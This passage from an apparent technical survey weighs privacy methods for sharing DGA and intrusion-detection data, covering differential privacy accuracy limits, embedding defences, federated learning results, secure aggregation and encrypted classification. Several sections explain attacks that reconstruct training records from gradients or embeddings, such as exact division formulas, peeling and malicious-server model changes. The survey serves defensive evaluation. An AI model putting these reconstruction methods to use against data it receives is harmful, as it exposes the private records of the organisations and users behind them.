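A 12-character string has 11 pairs of adjacent characters, which can set at most 22 bits with two hash functions. Two such strings with no bits in common can differ in up to 44 positions, so epsilon can reach 44 × 1.39, or about 61. An output could then be 4⁴⁴, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as likely for one string as for the other. Epsilon can be higher for longer names.

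This is far too weak to count as a formal guarantee. An attacker with the key who had to decide between those two strings could choose the one that agrees with more of the 44 bits and be wrong less than once in 100,000 attempts. Similar strings are better protected. Changing one character in the middle of a name affects at most eight bits, which gives an epsilon of about 11, but one output can still be 65,536 times as likely for one name as for the other.

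Repeated lookups weaken the protection further if the client chooses new random bits each time. At Aachen's average of about 20 lookups per name, a recipient who knew which encodings came from the same name could take the most common value of each bit and recover all 64 bits about 90% of the time. The client can prevent this by reusing the first randomised encoding, but then the recipient can easily recognise repeats. A better solution is for the client to send each name once and store the verdict.

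The client would need f = 0.989 to guarantee an epsilon of 1 for the same two 12-character strings. Each bit would then be right 50.6% of the time, barely more often than a coin flip. Adding noise to ordinary feature vectors has the same problem. If all 45 FANCI values could vary independently between 0 and 1, the standard method would need to add noise with a standard deviation of about 64 to each value to guarantee an epsilon of 1.

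*DPBloomfilter* (2025) and other designs also combine Bloom filters with differential privacy, but no choice of noise can avoid a basic conflict. If the guarantee covers every pair of records, it also covers pairs of one harmless and one malicious record. On a test with equal numbers of each, the accuracy of any classifier that sees only the protected features is therefore at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

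| Epsilon | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 6 | 99.8% |

Matching FANCI's 99.76% accuracy on such a test would require an epsilon of at least 6. That would still allow an attacker's confidence in a guess about a record to rise from 1% to about 80%.

Joint training can tolerate more noise than a classification service, because errors partly cancel out over many records, while the service needs a correct verdict on each one. Partners can also add noise while training a model instead of to each record, which gives a different kind of protection. An owner may only want to hide which harmless name somebody looked up, not the fact that it was harmless. If the guarantee covers only pairs of harmless names, the limit in the table no longer applies. In the extreme case, the client computes the verdict on its own machine and sends only that.

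### Add noise to embeddings

Noise strong enough to protect embeddings may also reduce accuracy. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked an image classifier trained with a form of split learning in which clients send the server both embeddings and updates to their own layers. Without noise, the attack could reconstruct the images completely. When they added noise to the embeddings at epsilon values from 5 down to 0.1, only the strongest noise, at 0.1, prevented reconstruction, and it reduced accuracy from 51% to 39%.

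That epsilon cannot cover every pair of images, at least if the noise was also present during testing. The images belonged to 100 classes, so an epsilon of 0.1 for every pair would limit accuracy to about 1.1%. PixelDP, the noise method, was designed for small changes to an image, such as altered pixels. A data owner should therefore ask which pairs of inputs a guarantee covers, since a low epsilon for changing a few pixels is little evidence that a recipient cannot tell two people apart.

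Wang and colleagues propose randomising the encoder instead. The client freezes the weights of its layers and learns a probability of keeping each weight. For each batch, it randomly selects which weights to keep, which hides from the server exactly which network produced the embeddings. In tests on images and wireless sensor data, the researchers report better accuracy and stronger resistance to attacks than with added noise.

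Theory can show which parts of an input are hard to recover from a noisy embedding. Researchers call schemes that transform each record separately for machine learning instance encoding. Suppose a client sends E(x) plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The Jacobian matrix of E describes how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. If its singular values are s₁, …, s_d, the expected squared error of any unbiased reconstruction is at least

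σ² · (1/s₁² + … + 1/s_d²).

One defence, InvL, uses the singular values of the encoder's Jacobian to decide how much noise to add to the features. A small singular value means the encoder's output barely changes when the record changes in a particular way, so noise easily hides that change. The formula suits continuous inputs, such as flow statistics, better than discrete ones, such as the characters of a domain name.

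The formula applies only to unbiased attackers, which is a serious restriction because it excludes those who favour plausible records. If the encoder passes on a single number unchanged except for added noise with standard deviation 10, the formula gives a squared error of at least 100. But an attacker who knows that the number lies between 0 and 1 can ignore the embedding, guess 0.5 and have a squared error of at most 0.25. A large minimum error therefore does not show that a record is safe from someone with good background knowledge.

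### Train the encoder to keep less

Pruning removes the parts of an embedding that reveal the most. Soteria estimates which numbers would help an attacker most and deletes them before the client sends the embedding. DISCO learns a filter that chooses what to delete for each record. Pruning reduces accuracy only slightly if the leak is concentrated in a few numbers, but the attacker may still work out the missing numbers from the rest.

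Adversarial training changes the encoder itself. The owner trains an inverse network and, at the same time, trains the encoder to minimise

L_verdict − λ · L_reconstruction.

L_verdict measures classification errors, L_reconstruction measures the inverse network's errors, and λ sets the weight given to privacy. The encoder scores better when the verdicts are right and the reconstructions are wrong. With a high λ, the encoder may also remove information that the classifier needs.

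*CausShield* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews these defences for vertical federated learning and split learning. It cites earlier work in which attackers with enough prior knowledge largely overcame noise, pruning and similar changes to embeddings. For example, an attacker who knows what a typical face looks like can fill in details that the defence removed.

They criticise adversarial training mainly because it reduces accuracy. Many defences also need labels or access to the whole model, which a partner who contributes only features may not have. A defence that learns alongside the main model offers little protection in the first rounds. Of the nine earlier defences they compare, they list only Soteria and InvL as ready to use before training starts.

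CausShield tries to separate the information that determines the verdict from everything else. For each image, it creates variants that keep what matters to the task, such as an object's shape, and change other parts, such as the background and lighting. The encoder then learns to give the original and its variants similar embeddings. This training needs no labels, and the client can do it before sending anything. Jiang and colleagues report better privacy and accuracy than seven other defences. They also tested CausShield against URVFL, a 2025 attack in which the server manipulates the client's encoder during training.

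In their theory, this should prevent reconstruction because images in the same class share the relevant features, so those features do not identify a particular image. But in security records, the relevant features can also be private. A phishing detector needs features that show which bank an email imitates, and those may reveal where the recipient has an account. A DGA detector depends less on which website somebody misspelled, so it may be a better candidate. The owner would still have to find changes to a domain name that leave the verdict the same, and the experiments on images do not show how to do that.

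Whichever defence the owner chooses, the final test needs a new inverse network trained from scratch on the protected embeddings. An encoder can learn to defeat the network it trained against without removing information that another network could use. The simulated attacker should also know how the defence works and have the same background data as the real recipient.

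## Compare with sharing models or computing on encrypted data

If altered features still reveal too much or make detection too unreliable, partners can exchange trained models instead of data about individual records. A client that only needs verdicts can use a service that computes on encrypted records. But models can still leak their training data, and encrypted computation is slow.

### How much joint training helps

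Drichel and colleagues tested joint training for DGA detection with harmless names from four networks: Aachen, Masaryk, CESNET and the industrial company Siemens. They trained three types of neural network with every combination of two, three or four partners, tested each result on all four networks, and repeated everything five times. With a baseline in which each organisation trained alone, this took 13,440 evaluation runs. They compared four approaches:

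- In federated learning, each partner trains the current joint model on its own names and sends the others the changes to the weights. Everyone adds the average change to the model and repeats the process.
- In feature extractor sharing, each partner trains its own network, removes the final layer and sends the others the rest.
- In an ensemble, partners exchange complete classifiers and combine the verdicts.
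- In teacher-student learning, a partner has the others' classifiers label its names, then trains a new classifier on those labels.

The table shows the share of harmless names that Endgame, one of the three networks, wrongly flagged. The middle columns are for four and three partners, and the federated row is for the version with the lowest overall average.

| Approach | Networks that took part | Networks that did not | All tests |
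|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 0.32% | 2.17% | 1.70% |
| Federated learning | 0.58% | 1.40% | 0.82% |
| Feature extractor sharing | 0.29% | 1.80% | 1.13% |
| Teacher-student | 1.82% | 2.25% | 2.01% |
| Ensemble | 2.49% | 2.49% | 2.35% |

Only federated learning and feature extractor sharing reduced the overall false-alarm rate. Teacher-student learning also defeats its purpose if the other partners run their own classifiers, because a partner then has to send them its names.

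Drichel and colleagues report the drop from 1.70% to 0.82% as a 51.7% reduction, but its size depends partly on how they averaged. Only a quarter of the tests of separately trained classifiers were on the classifier's own network, whereas 64% of the tests of joint classifiers were on a participating network. If 64% of the tests of separately trained classifiers had been on their own network, those classifiers would have averaged about 0.99%, and federated learning would have reduced that by only about 17%.

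The benefit therefore depends on where an organisation uses the detector. On networks that took part, federated learning produced almost twice as many false alarms as training alone. Feature extractor sharing prevented about 220 false alarms per million harmless names, which is a small gain for a hospital that already has plenty of its own data. On unfamiliar networks, federated learning cut false alarms by about a third, so it is more useful to a company that sells detection to new customers.

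### Sharing an extractor is different from sharing features

In feature extractor sharing, a hospital sends the trained weights of its extractor E, but not the features E(s) of any of its names. The recipient runs its own names through all the partners' extractors, joins the outputs and trains a new final layer on them.

The recipient therefore has no vectors to search for a known name. Drichel and colleagues consider reconstruction a minor threat for this reason, and because attempts to reverse complex models often work poorly in practice.

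The weights can still contain traces of the names that the hospital trained on. Drichel and colleagues knew of no research on membership inference against a model shared without its final layer. The missing layer may not hinder an attack much, since the recipient has to train a replacement anyway and could then attack the completed classifier. But the replacement would not reproduce the original scores exactly, so the attack might be less reliable.

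An organisation should be careful not to share an extractor with one partner and embeddings from it with another. If the partners cooperate, they can use both the weights and the vectors in the reconstruction attacks on embeddings.

### How gradients reveal training data

In federated learning, the information about individual records is in the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Suppose that a network's first layer computes z = Wx + b, where x is a feature vector, W contains the weights and b the biases. If ℓ is the error on this one record, then

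∂ℓ/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂ℓ/∂zᵢ) · xⱼ and ∂ℓ/∂bᵢ = ∂ℓ/∂zᵢ.

Dividing the first by the second gives

xⱼ = (∂ℓ/∂Wᵢⱼ) / (∂ℓ/∂bᵢ).

For example, if a neuron's bias gradient is 0.4 and the gradient of one of its weights is 0.08, the corresponding feature is 0.2. A single neuron with a nonzero bias gradient is enough to recover the whole feature vector.

Partners usually train on batches of records and sum the records' gradients, so the division generally gives a weighted average of the records. *FedDef* proves that its version of the exact formula works only for a batch of one. An attacker can instead guess the records and labels, calculate the gradient they would produce, and adjust the guess until that gradient matches the real one.

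Some networks allow exact recovery from larger batches. Many neurons output zero for some records, and those records add nothing to the neurons' gradients. If only one record in a batch activates a particular neuron, the division recovers that record exactly. The attacker can then subtract that record's contribution from the full gradient, which may isolate another record.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses a peeling method borrowed from codes that repair lost data. The method recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from a single round of honest training, and over 90% of batches of several hundred when the model was manipulated. The eight benchmarks include tabular data, the format of most intrusion-detection features.

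*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that recovers exact tabular records from large batches and provides a certificate that each one is correct, so attackers can now check their results. Tabular data has seemed safer than images because it is hard to tell by eye whether a reconstructed row of numbers is right.

Partners who send updated weights instead of gradients may not be any safer. As *Differential Privacy* (2025) explains, an attacker who knows the learning rate η can estimate the gradient from the weights before and after an update:

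g = (θ_before − θ_after) / η.

This is exact for one ordinary gradient step, but a partner may take thousands of steps before sending an update, so the results for single steps do not carry over directly. In the best federated version of the DGA study, each partner went through its entire training set of about 446,000 names between updates.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) found that a server that follows the protocol is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern networks by searching for images whose gradient matches, even when the batch contains only one. That finding does not cover exact calculations like the division above. An intrusion detector that feeds features straight into a fully connected layer, as *FedDef* assumes, is more vulnerable to such calculations.

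The information a successful attack reveals depends on the network's input. If partners train on FANCI's features, even a perfect attack recovers only the vectors they would otherwise have shared. But Endgame takes the characters of the domain name as input, so a perfect attack on its gradients would reveal the name itself. In the worst case, federated training of a character-based detector could disclose more than sharing FANCI vectors. No published study appears to have tested this attack on a DGA detector.

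### Evidence from intrusion detection and traffic classification

*FedDef* tested gradient attacks on intrusion detectors. The table shows part of one record from KDD99, an old intrusion dataset, and its reconstruction under different defences. The protocol and service are numerical codes, and the other two features are scaled between 0 and 1.

| | Duration | Protocol | Service | Bytes sent | Detector accuracy |
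|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 0 | 2 | 12 | 0.000201 | – |
| No defence | 0 | 2 | 12 | 0.000460 | 99.6% |
| Soteria | 0 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 99.4% |
| Removing small gradients | 0.11 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 98.9% |
| Differential privacy | 0.10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 98.5% |
| Instahide, which mixes records | 0 | 1 | 26 | 0 | 95.0% |

Without a defence, the attack recovered the duration, protocol and service exactly, but its estimate of the number of bytes was more than twice the true value. The reconstruction still scores as almost perfect because the byte error is tiny on the scaled range. Soteria did not protect the duration, protocol or service.

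*FedDef* proposes training on artificial records instead of real ones. For each real record, the client searches for an artificial one that is very different but produces nearly the same gradient. In tests on four datasets, the reconstructions were up to seven times further from the originals than with the next-best defence, and accuracy fell by at most 3%.

The tests probably overstate the danger for larger batches, because the attacker reconstructed one record at a time and already had the others in the batch. But imperfect reconstructions can still cause harm. *FedDef* also used recovered harmless traffic to train a generator of malicious traffic that looks normal. Some of the generated traffic evaded Kitsune, another intrusion detector, even when the clients had used differential privacy.

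A partner can attack without seeing anyone else's gradients. Zhang and Ye, in *Can Federated Network Traffic Classification Protect Private Dataset?*, describe an attacker who joins the training and receives only the joint model. The attacker uses this model to train a GAN that generates traffic the model assigns to a chosen class, such as Netflix. The attacker also adds the generated traffic to its own training data, which influences later versions of the joint model.

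Zhang and Ye had a victim train on recent Netflix or YouTube traffic that differed from the attacker's older public data. They generated 500 samples for each service and compared them with 1,450 private originals. They report matching 476 of the Netflix samples and 459 of the YouTube samples with one to three originals each, and conclude that the attack extracts original data.

The matching rule is too lenient to support that conclusion. For each generated sample, Zhang and Ye used four similarity measures to list the closest 5% of the originals, about 72 per list, and looked for originals that appeared on all four lists. Similar measures tend to produce similar lists, so even a poor imitation could have a few originals on all four. When they required the same original to rank first on every measure they had tried, no matches remained.

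The experiment also did not test how many matches ordinary Netflix traffic from outside the private dataset would produce. It is therefore stronger evidence that a partner can learn the general pattern of a class of private traffic than that a partner can recover individual records. That pattern can still be sensitive if only one partner has that kind of traffic.

### Hide individual updates with secure aggregation

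Secure aggregation lets partners compute the sum of their updates without revealing each one. Suppose that three hospitals have updates of 5, 2 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. With random numbers of 71 for the first and second hospitals, 38 for the first and third, and 16 for the second and third, they send

5 + 71 + 38 = 114, 2 − 71 + 16 = −53, and 4 − 38 − 16 = −50.

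The random numbers cancel out when added, leaving the correct total of 11. A real update contains many thousands of numbers, and practical protocols must also handle partners who lose their connection. Drichel and colleagues consider the extra overhead easily manageable for their four partners.

As with pooled records, secure aggregation offers little protection when the group is small. Either of two hospitals can subtract its own update from the total to recover the other's, and any three of four partners can together recover the fourth's. Someone who sees only the total can also treat it as the gradient of one large batch, so secure aggregation does not fully protect against attacks that work on batches of several hundred records.

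*ARES* (2026) describes another attack, LOKI, in which a dishonest server sends each client a differently modified model so that the clients' gradients do not mix when they are added. LOKI works only if the network's inputs are never negative, but the scaled traffic features in *FedDef* meet that condition. Partners can guard against this attack by comparing fingerprints of the models they receive. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check that clients can run before training to detect suspicious changes to a model's weights.

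A product described as "encrypted" may not use secure aggregation. In Mankotia, Conte de Leon and Rimal's *FedPrIDS* (2026), a federated intrusion detector, organisations encrypt their updates, but the server decrypts each one before combining them. The encryption therefore protects the updates only from outsiders. Decrypting each update also lets the server reject those that differ too much from the rest, a check that secure aggregation makes harder.

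Secure aggregation does not hide the joint model from the partners, who receive a new version after every round. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that an attacker among the partners can follow how the model's response to a record changes over time.

### Limit what the model learns from each record

Partners can also train the joint model with differential privacy. The usual method, DP-SGD, first limits the length of each record's gradient g to a maximum C:

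g ← g · min(1, C / ‖g‖).

Differentially private training limits the size of each record's gradient, averages the gradients, adds random noise and updates the weights. The limit prevents an unusual record from having a very large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains. Partners who add the noise themselves also gain some protection against the server.

Maia, Ray and colleagues measured the effect on DGA detection in *An end-to-end framework for private DGA detection as a service* (first released in 2023, published in a journal in 2024). The table shows the accuracy of their convolutional network (CNN), the most accurate of their three model types when no noise was added. The last column is for a version that also identifies the DGA.

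| Epsilon | Malicious or harmless | Which DGA |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy guarantee | 99% | 88% |
| 5 | 93% | 53% |
| 2 | 93% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 25% |

At an epsilon of 0.1, the classifier reaches 90%, well above the 52.5% limit for noisy feature vectors. This is because the noise affects only training, and the detector receives each new name unaltered. The guarantee therefore protects the training data but not the names a client later submits for classification.

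Even the smaller drop in accuracy, from 99% to 93%, means about seven times as many errors. Maia and colleagues also used a list of popular websites as their harmless names. Drichel and colleagues found that classifiers trained on such a list flagged 34–60% of harmless NXDs, so accuracy on a hospital's failed lookups could be quite different.

Mankotia and colleagues report a better trade-off for intrusion detection. With epsilon settings from 0.5 to 2, differential privacy reduced accuracy by at most about 2.5%, and federated training was still 8–15% more accurate than training alone. The five organisations were fictitious, and the researchers made their data by splitting public datasets.

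The reported epsilons come from a noise formula that covers one training step, but each record is used in 100 steps, five in each of 20 rounds. Adding up the epsilons for all the steps would turn a setting of 1 into a total of 100. More precise accounting could give a much lower total, but the article does not report one. A data owner should ask for the epsilon of the entire training process.

Even a low total does not hide patterns across many records, such as thousands of failed lookups from one program.

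### Get a verdict without revealing the name

Secure multi-party computation can protect the names that a client submits to a classification service. It relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts. To share the number 1, for example, a client can give 83 to one server and 18 to another. The parts add up to 101, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 100. Neither server can learn anything about the number from its part alone.

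The design by Maia and colleagues applies this to a whole classifier:

1. The client pads or shortens the domain name to 64 characters and represents each one by a row of 128 digits, with a single 1 marking the character and zeros elsewhere.
2. The client splits this table into shares for two or three servers, and the provider does the same with the classifier's weights.
3. The servers compute the network's layers on the shares. Each can add shares by itself, but they have to exchange messages to multiply shared numbers.
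4. Each server sends its share of the verdict to the client, who combines them.

The provider never receives the name or the verdict, and the client never receives the model. The design relies on the servers following the protocol and not combining their shares.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Classification-as-a-Service for DGA Detection* (2021) compared four general frameworks for private machine learning: PySyft, TF-Encrypted, MP2ML and SecureQ8. Existing DGA detectors were too slow to run in them. Simplified detectors cut delay by up to 95% and data traffic by up to 97% while losing less than 0.17% accuracy, but real-time classification between two parties was still impossible.

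Maia and colleagues report that every model in that comparison took more than a second, even without network delays, and exchanged over 190 MB. The provider also had to reveal the network's first layer, which could leak information about its training data. Maia and colleagues' design keeps that layer secret.

Quantisation, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32, further reduced the overhead. The table shows the resulting overhead of classifying one name.

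| Network | Servers | Time | Message rounds | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fully connected network | 3 | 0.06 s | 2,469 | 12 MB |
| CNN | 3 | 0.22 s | 7,371 | 12 MB |
| Recurrent network | 3 | 6.0 s | 137,044 | 545 MB |
| Simple fully connected network | 2 | 13.8 s | 42,723 | 3.8 GB |
| CNN | 2 | 14.1 s | 51,795 | 3.9 GB |
| Recurrent network | 2 | 60.3 s | 310,659 | 15.4 GB |

With three servers, quantisation cut the running time by 23–42% without a measurable loss of accuracy. The 2023 version reports a 15% reduction, but its timings match those in the journal article and support the higher range. No newer timings for encrypted DGA detection appear to have been published.

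These times come from servers on a fast local network. If each message round took 10 milliseconds, as it might between distant data centres, the three-server CNN would need over a minute per name. Placing the servers close together avoids this delay, but the client should still make sure that independent organisations control them.

The volume of data is also a problem. Classifying Aachen's 35.8 million distinct failed names from 31 days would mean transferring about 440 terabytes with the three-server CNN, an average of 1.3 gigabits per second, or about 140,000 terabytes with two servers. The client could reduce this by first removing names it recognises as harmless.

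The quantised CNN is only about 0.45 MB, so the servers exchange about 27 times as much data to classify one name as it would take to send the client the entire model. If the provider is willing to release the model, the client can run it locally, which reveals no names and uses far fewer resources. Encrypted classification makes sense mainly when the provider wants to keep the model or its training data secret.

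The table compares these arrangements with sharing records or features. The costs for encrypted classification exclude the slower recurrent network.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Remaining threats | Cost | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | The recipient sees every name. | The recipient can read and confirm names and infer other facts. | No loss of accuracy | The recipient must protect the names and not misuse them. |
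| Plain features | The recipient sees one vector per name. | Reconstruction of guessable names, confirmation of known names, attribute inference | Little computation, but a limited choice of classifiers | The recipient must not attack the vectors or pass them on. |
| Altered features | The recipient sees one altered vector or bit string per name. | All three, depending on the method; with Bloom encodings, anyone who has the key can confirm names. | Some loss of accuracy; mainly missed infections in Nitz and Mandal's tests | Any key must stay secret from recipients. |
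| Model updates with secure aggregation | The server and partners see the total update and the joint model. | Reconstruction by a dishonest server or in a small group, membership inference, facts about the group's networks | Repeated training rounds; more false alarms on partners' own networks in the DGA study | Partners must not collude, and the server must send everyone the same model. |
| Encrypted classification | Each server sees random-looking shares, and only the client sees the verdict. | None of the three for the client's names if the servers behave; verdicts may leak the provider's training data. | 0.06–0.22 s and 12 MB per name with three servers; about 14 s and 4 GB with two | The servers must follow the protocol and not combine their shares. |
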